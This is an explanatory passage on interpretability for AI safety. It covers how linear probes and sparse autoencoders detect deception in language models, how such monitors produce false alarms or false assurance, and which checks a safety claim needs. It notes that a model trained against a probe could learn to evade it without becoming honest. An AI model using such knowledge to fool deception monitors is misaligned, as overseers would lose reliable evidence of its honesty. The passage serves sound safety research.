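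Researchers can randomise the autoencoder as well as the network. If they replace its learned directions with random ones and keep the trained network, the change in score shows how much the score depends on what the autoencoder learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examines whether sparse autoencoders beat random baselines.

The main alternative to the autoencoder is the probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on hidden representations with labelled examples. A probe can find the direction that best marks deception even when no single autoencoder feature shows it, either because the direction is missing from the autoencoder's list or because it lies in the part of h that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. However, the autoencoder might reveal a concept nobody had thought to label.

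Google DeepMind's interpretability team lost confidence in that advantage. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists a progress update in which the team reported negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks and gave the research a lower priority. By December 2025, Nanda and colleagues described a wider move from reverse-engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic kept using sparse autoencoders but added other tools. In a benchmark where AI agents investigated a deliberately misaligned model, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that agents with the sentence-writing tool outperformed those with the alternatives.

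### Probes for deception

A linear probe for deception computes a score w·h + c from a hidden representation h and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Training sets w and c so that the score separates honest from deceptive answers.

Labelling those answers correctly is difficult. A false answer may be a mistake, and it is deceptive only if the model represents the truth but says something else in order to mislead. If researchers instruct a model to lie, the probe may learn to detect the instruction. If they train a model to deceive, the training may leave traces that spontaneous deception would lack. Natural cases avoid both problems but are rare, and to label them researchers must infer from behaviour what the model was trying to do, which is what the probe was supposed to reveal.

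A probe with a high detection rate can also produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a probe flags 95% of deceptive transcripts and 1% of honest ones, and that 100 transcripts in a million are deceptive. It will flag 95 deceptive transcripts and about 10,000 honest ones, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. The probe is still useful for choosing which transcripts people should read, because it cuts a million down to about 10,000 and misses only five deceptive ones.

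When a probe is used to declare a model honest, the share of deceptive cases it misses matters most. The number of known deceptive cases limits how precisely researchers can estimate that share. A probe that catches all 30 of 30 known cases could still have a miss rate of up to 9.5%, at 95% confidence. If it catches 300 of 300, the limit falls to 1%. Both limits assume that deception in real use resembles the test cases, which adding more test cases of the same kind cannot establish.

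### False discoveries and rival explanations

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that appeared to predict the people's emotions. They had tested so many regions that some passed the statistical threshold by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reproduces the effect with the language model BERT after replacing its weights with random ones. The paper runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the network and looks for directions in its hidden representations that correlate with whether a sentence is positive. Some correlations passed the usual threshold of p < 0.05.

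With 200 independent correlations and no real relationship, about ten will pass the 0.05 threshold by chance. The simplest correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.00025 here. But the researchers also trained a probe on the random network, and it predicted sentiment better than guessing. A correction for multiple tests does not remove this kind of result, because the words of the review leave information about sentiment even in a network that has not learned to extract it.

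The remedy is to compare the trained network with random ones instead of with guessing. Researchers repeat the whole analysis on B randomised networks and count the number k that score at least as high as the trained one:

p = (k + 1)/(B + 1).

With 20 random networks and k = 0, p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. If the trained network's probe is 84% accurate and the best random network's is 80%, the result may pass the test, but training's contribution is closer to 4 percentage points than to the 34 points by which the probe beats guessing. In the researchers' own tests on probes, comparing against random networks removed some false discoveries and made other effects substantially smaller.

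A harder problem is that several incompatible explanations may fit equally well, even when a finding depends on the trained weights. A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly carries out some behaviour by itself. Suppose neurons A and B each detect the same pattern, and the network acts if either one is active. A circuit containing only A reproduces the network's behaviour on every input, and so does one containing only B. The two circuits are equally small, so choosing the simpler one isn't possible. Switching off either neuron alone changes nothing, so researchers have to switch off both to show that the network has two routes to the same action. A safety monitor that tracked only A would miss the action whenever B alone triggered it.

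*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* expresses the problem in general terms. An explanation e should answer questions q about a network, such as what the output would be if a given neuron were switched off. Its average error is

L(e) = average over q of D(network's answer, e's answer),

where D measures the difference between the two answers. An explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the smallest error. The paper cites exhaustive searches of small networks by Méloux and colleagues, which found many incompatible circuits even after requiring each one to be both accurate and minimal. They found such circuits in random networks too. Sutter and colleagues reached a similar result for causal abstraction, a method that matches parts of a network to the steps of a proposed algorithm.

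More data from the same tests does not help, because the rival explanations predict the same results. Researchers have to run different tests, usually by intervening on more parts of the network at once, or report every explanation that still fits the evidence. Some researchers hold that a network implements one true algorithm and that better methods will find it. The paper replies that they, too, need evidence that distinguishes that algorithm from its rivals.

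### Eight requirements

Each requirement below answers a failure that has already misled researchers, either in the compression dispute or in a related one.

| Requirement | Failure it answers |
|---|---|
| A well-defined quantity | The true I(X;T) was infinite or constant, so the 2017 plots tracked something else |
| A check where the answer is known | People trusted saliency maps because they looked right, without a correct map to compare them with |
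| Stability under arbitrary choices | Compression appeared or vanished with the width of the bins |
| A random-network baseline | Sparse autoencoders earned similar scores on trained and random language models |
| An intervention | Noisier gradients coincided with compression, which persisted when researchers removed the random batches |
| A prediction fixed in advance | Successful edits seemed to confirm where a model stored a fact, until researchers tested whether tracing predicted the best layer to edit |
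| Independent replication | The first team did not report the ReLU result that limited its claim, and critics found it with the shared code |
| A stated scope | Results from small tanh networks became a theory of deep learning in general |

Safety claims are often negative findings, which makes these requirements harder to meet. Suppose a developer runs a deception probe on 50,000 transcripts from a new model, and it flags 1.2% of them. The probe wrongly flags 1% of honest transcripts and detects 90% of deceptive test cases. The developer concludes that the model is not deceptive.

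**Quantity.** "Not deceptive" needs a number. If the two rates hold for the new model, the share of deceptive transcripts is

(flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate) = (1.2 − 1)/(90 − 1) ≈ 0.2%,

or about one in 450. The developer might want to claim a share below one in 10,000. Deception at that level would add less than 0.01 percentage points to the flagged share, while chance variation in a sample of this size is about 0.05 points. The probe therefore can't support that claim, however well it does on the other requirements. It might support a claim that fewer than one transcript in 100 is deceptive.

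Even this weaker claim depends on the 90% detection rate. A fair test of that rate would use models whose answers are known: one team would train several models, some of them to deceive, and another team would apply the probe without knowing which ones. If the detection rate fell to 20% on kinds of deception the probe wasn't trained on, the same 1.2% of flags would imply a deceptive share of about 1.05%, and the claim would fail.

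The estimate should be stable under reasonable changes to each of the developer's choices: the layer, the threshold, the training examples and the way to average over words. Here, a different sample of honest transcripts might reduce the estimated deception to zero, since that would happen if the false-alarm rate were 1.2% instead of 1%.

Tools for reading hidden representations often contain less visible choices. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved one such tool partly by discarding groups of representations that gave poor readings and by filtering out spurious words afterwards. They present the work as preliminary and report that the new version recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, which is a good reason to filter. But if a developer adjusted the filter while auditing a new model, the filter could also remove inconvenient readings.

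The developer should train the same kind of probe on a randomised copy of the network, using the same transcripts. If that probe detects 80% of the deceptive cases, most of the original probe's 90% detection rate could come from the wording of the transcripts. A program that read only the text might then do almost as well, and the original probe would offer little protection against deception that doesn't show in the text.

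**Intervention.** Steering the model along the probe's direction w should make it deceive more often, and steering it against w should make it deceive less often. Both effects should be larger than those of equal pushes in random directions. A probe that fails this test can still be useful, because it may detect a side effect of deception. But further training could remove the side effect and leave the deception, so the developer would have less reason to trust the probe on the next version of the model.

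**Prediction.** The developer should write down the layer, the threshold and the limit of one in 100 before running the probe on the new model. The developer can also predict how the readings will change, for example that the probe will flag more transcripts when a prompt gives the model a reason to hide a mistake. If the probe doesn't flag more transcripts in that case, the result counts against the probe, even if the model is honest in every other transcript.

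Another team should replicate the finding by training its own probe on its own examples. Current outside reviews usually check less than this. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is by its own description relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. A review of this kind can reveal gaps in an argument, but can't reveal that a measurement was wrong. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* likewise examined how transparent and verifiable the card was, without evaluating the models directly.

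If the probe passed every check, the developer could report an estimate that fewer than one transcript in 100 contains deception similar to that in the test cases, for this version of the model and these kinds of task. The developer could no longer rely on the estimate after training the model further, especially if that training rewarded low scores on the probe, because the model could then learn to avoid the probe without becoming more honest.

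### Acting on imperfect evidence

Companies will release models whether or not interpretability researchers agree on methods. If a release decision ignores an imperfect probe, it rests on the remaining evidence, which is also imperfect. In the Sonnet 4.5 case, behavioural tests gave a misalignment rate of 0%, and a rough intervention on the network showed that this figure was misleading. If steering had first had to meet all eight requirements, the figure would have gone uncorrected. Lindsey's concern about written reasoning strengthens the case for using imperfect internal evidence, because the alternatives may be getting worse.

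*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts much of this pragmatic view but points out that a tool chosen for its usefulness can still produce false discoveries if nobody compares it with a baseline. It also argues that these checks can be done with little compute. Researchers can shuffle labels, randomise one block of a large network or rotate its representations without retraining it, and several of these checks need at most one pass through the network. The paper exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to suggest hypotheses.

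How much an imperfect test is worth depends on which way its result points. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a new model is seriously deceptive. A test raises an alarm for half of all deceptive models and for 5% of honest ones. Bayes' rule gives the chance of deception after each result:

| Result | Chance that the model is deceptive |
|---|---|
| Before the test | 1% |
| Alarm | 9% |
| No alarm | 0.5% |

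A positive result makes deception nine times as likely, which could easily justify a delay and further investigation. A negative result only halves the chance of deception, because the test misses so many deceptive models. It can therefore be far too weak to justify ending an investigation.

The standard of evidence should depend on how much harm acting on a wrong result could do. When researchers use a feature to choose which transcripts to read, a mistake wastes some of their time, and a known false-alarm rate is enough. When a company uses internal readings to decide whether its behavioural tests are trustworthy, as with the 43% figure for Mythos 5.2, it also needs a random-network baseline, a check that the result holds under other thresholds, and an intervention that measures the effect on behaviour. If the readings are a reason to remove a safeguard or to publish a model's weights,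 which can't be undone, they should meet all eight requirements. A company that can't meet them can still publish what it found, but it should ignore the reassuring reading when it makes the decision.
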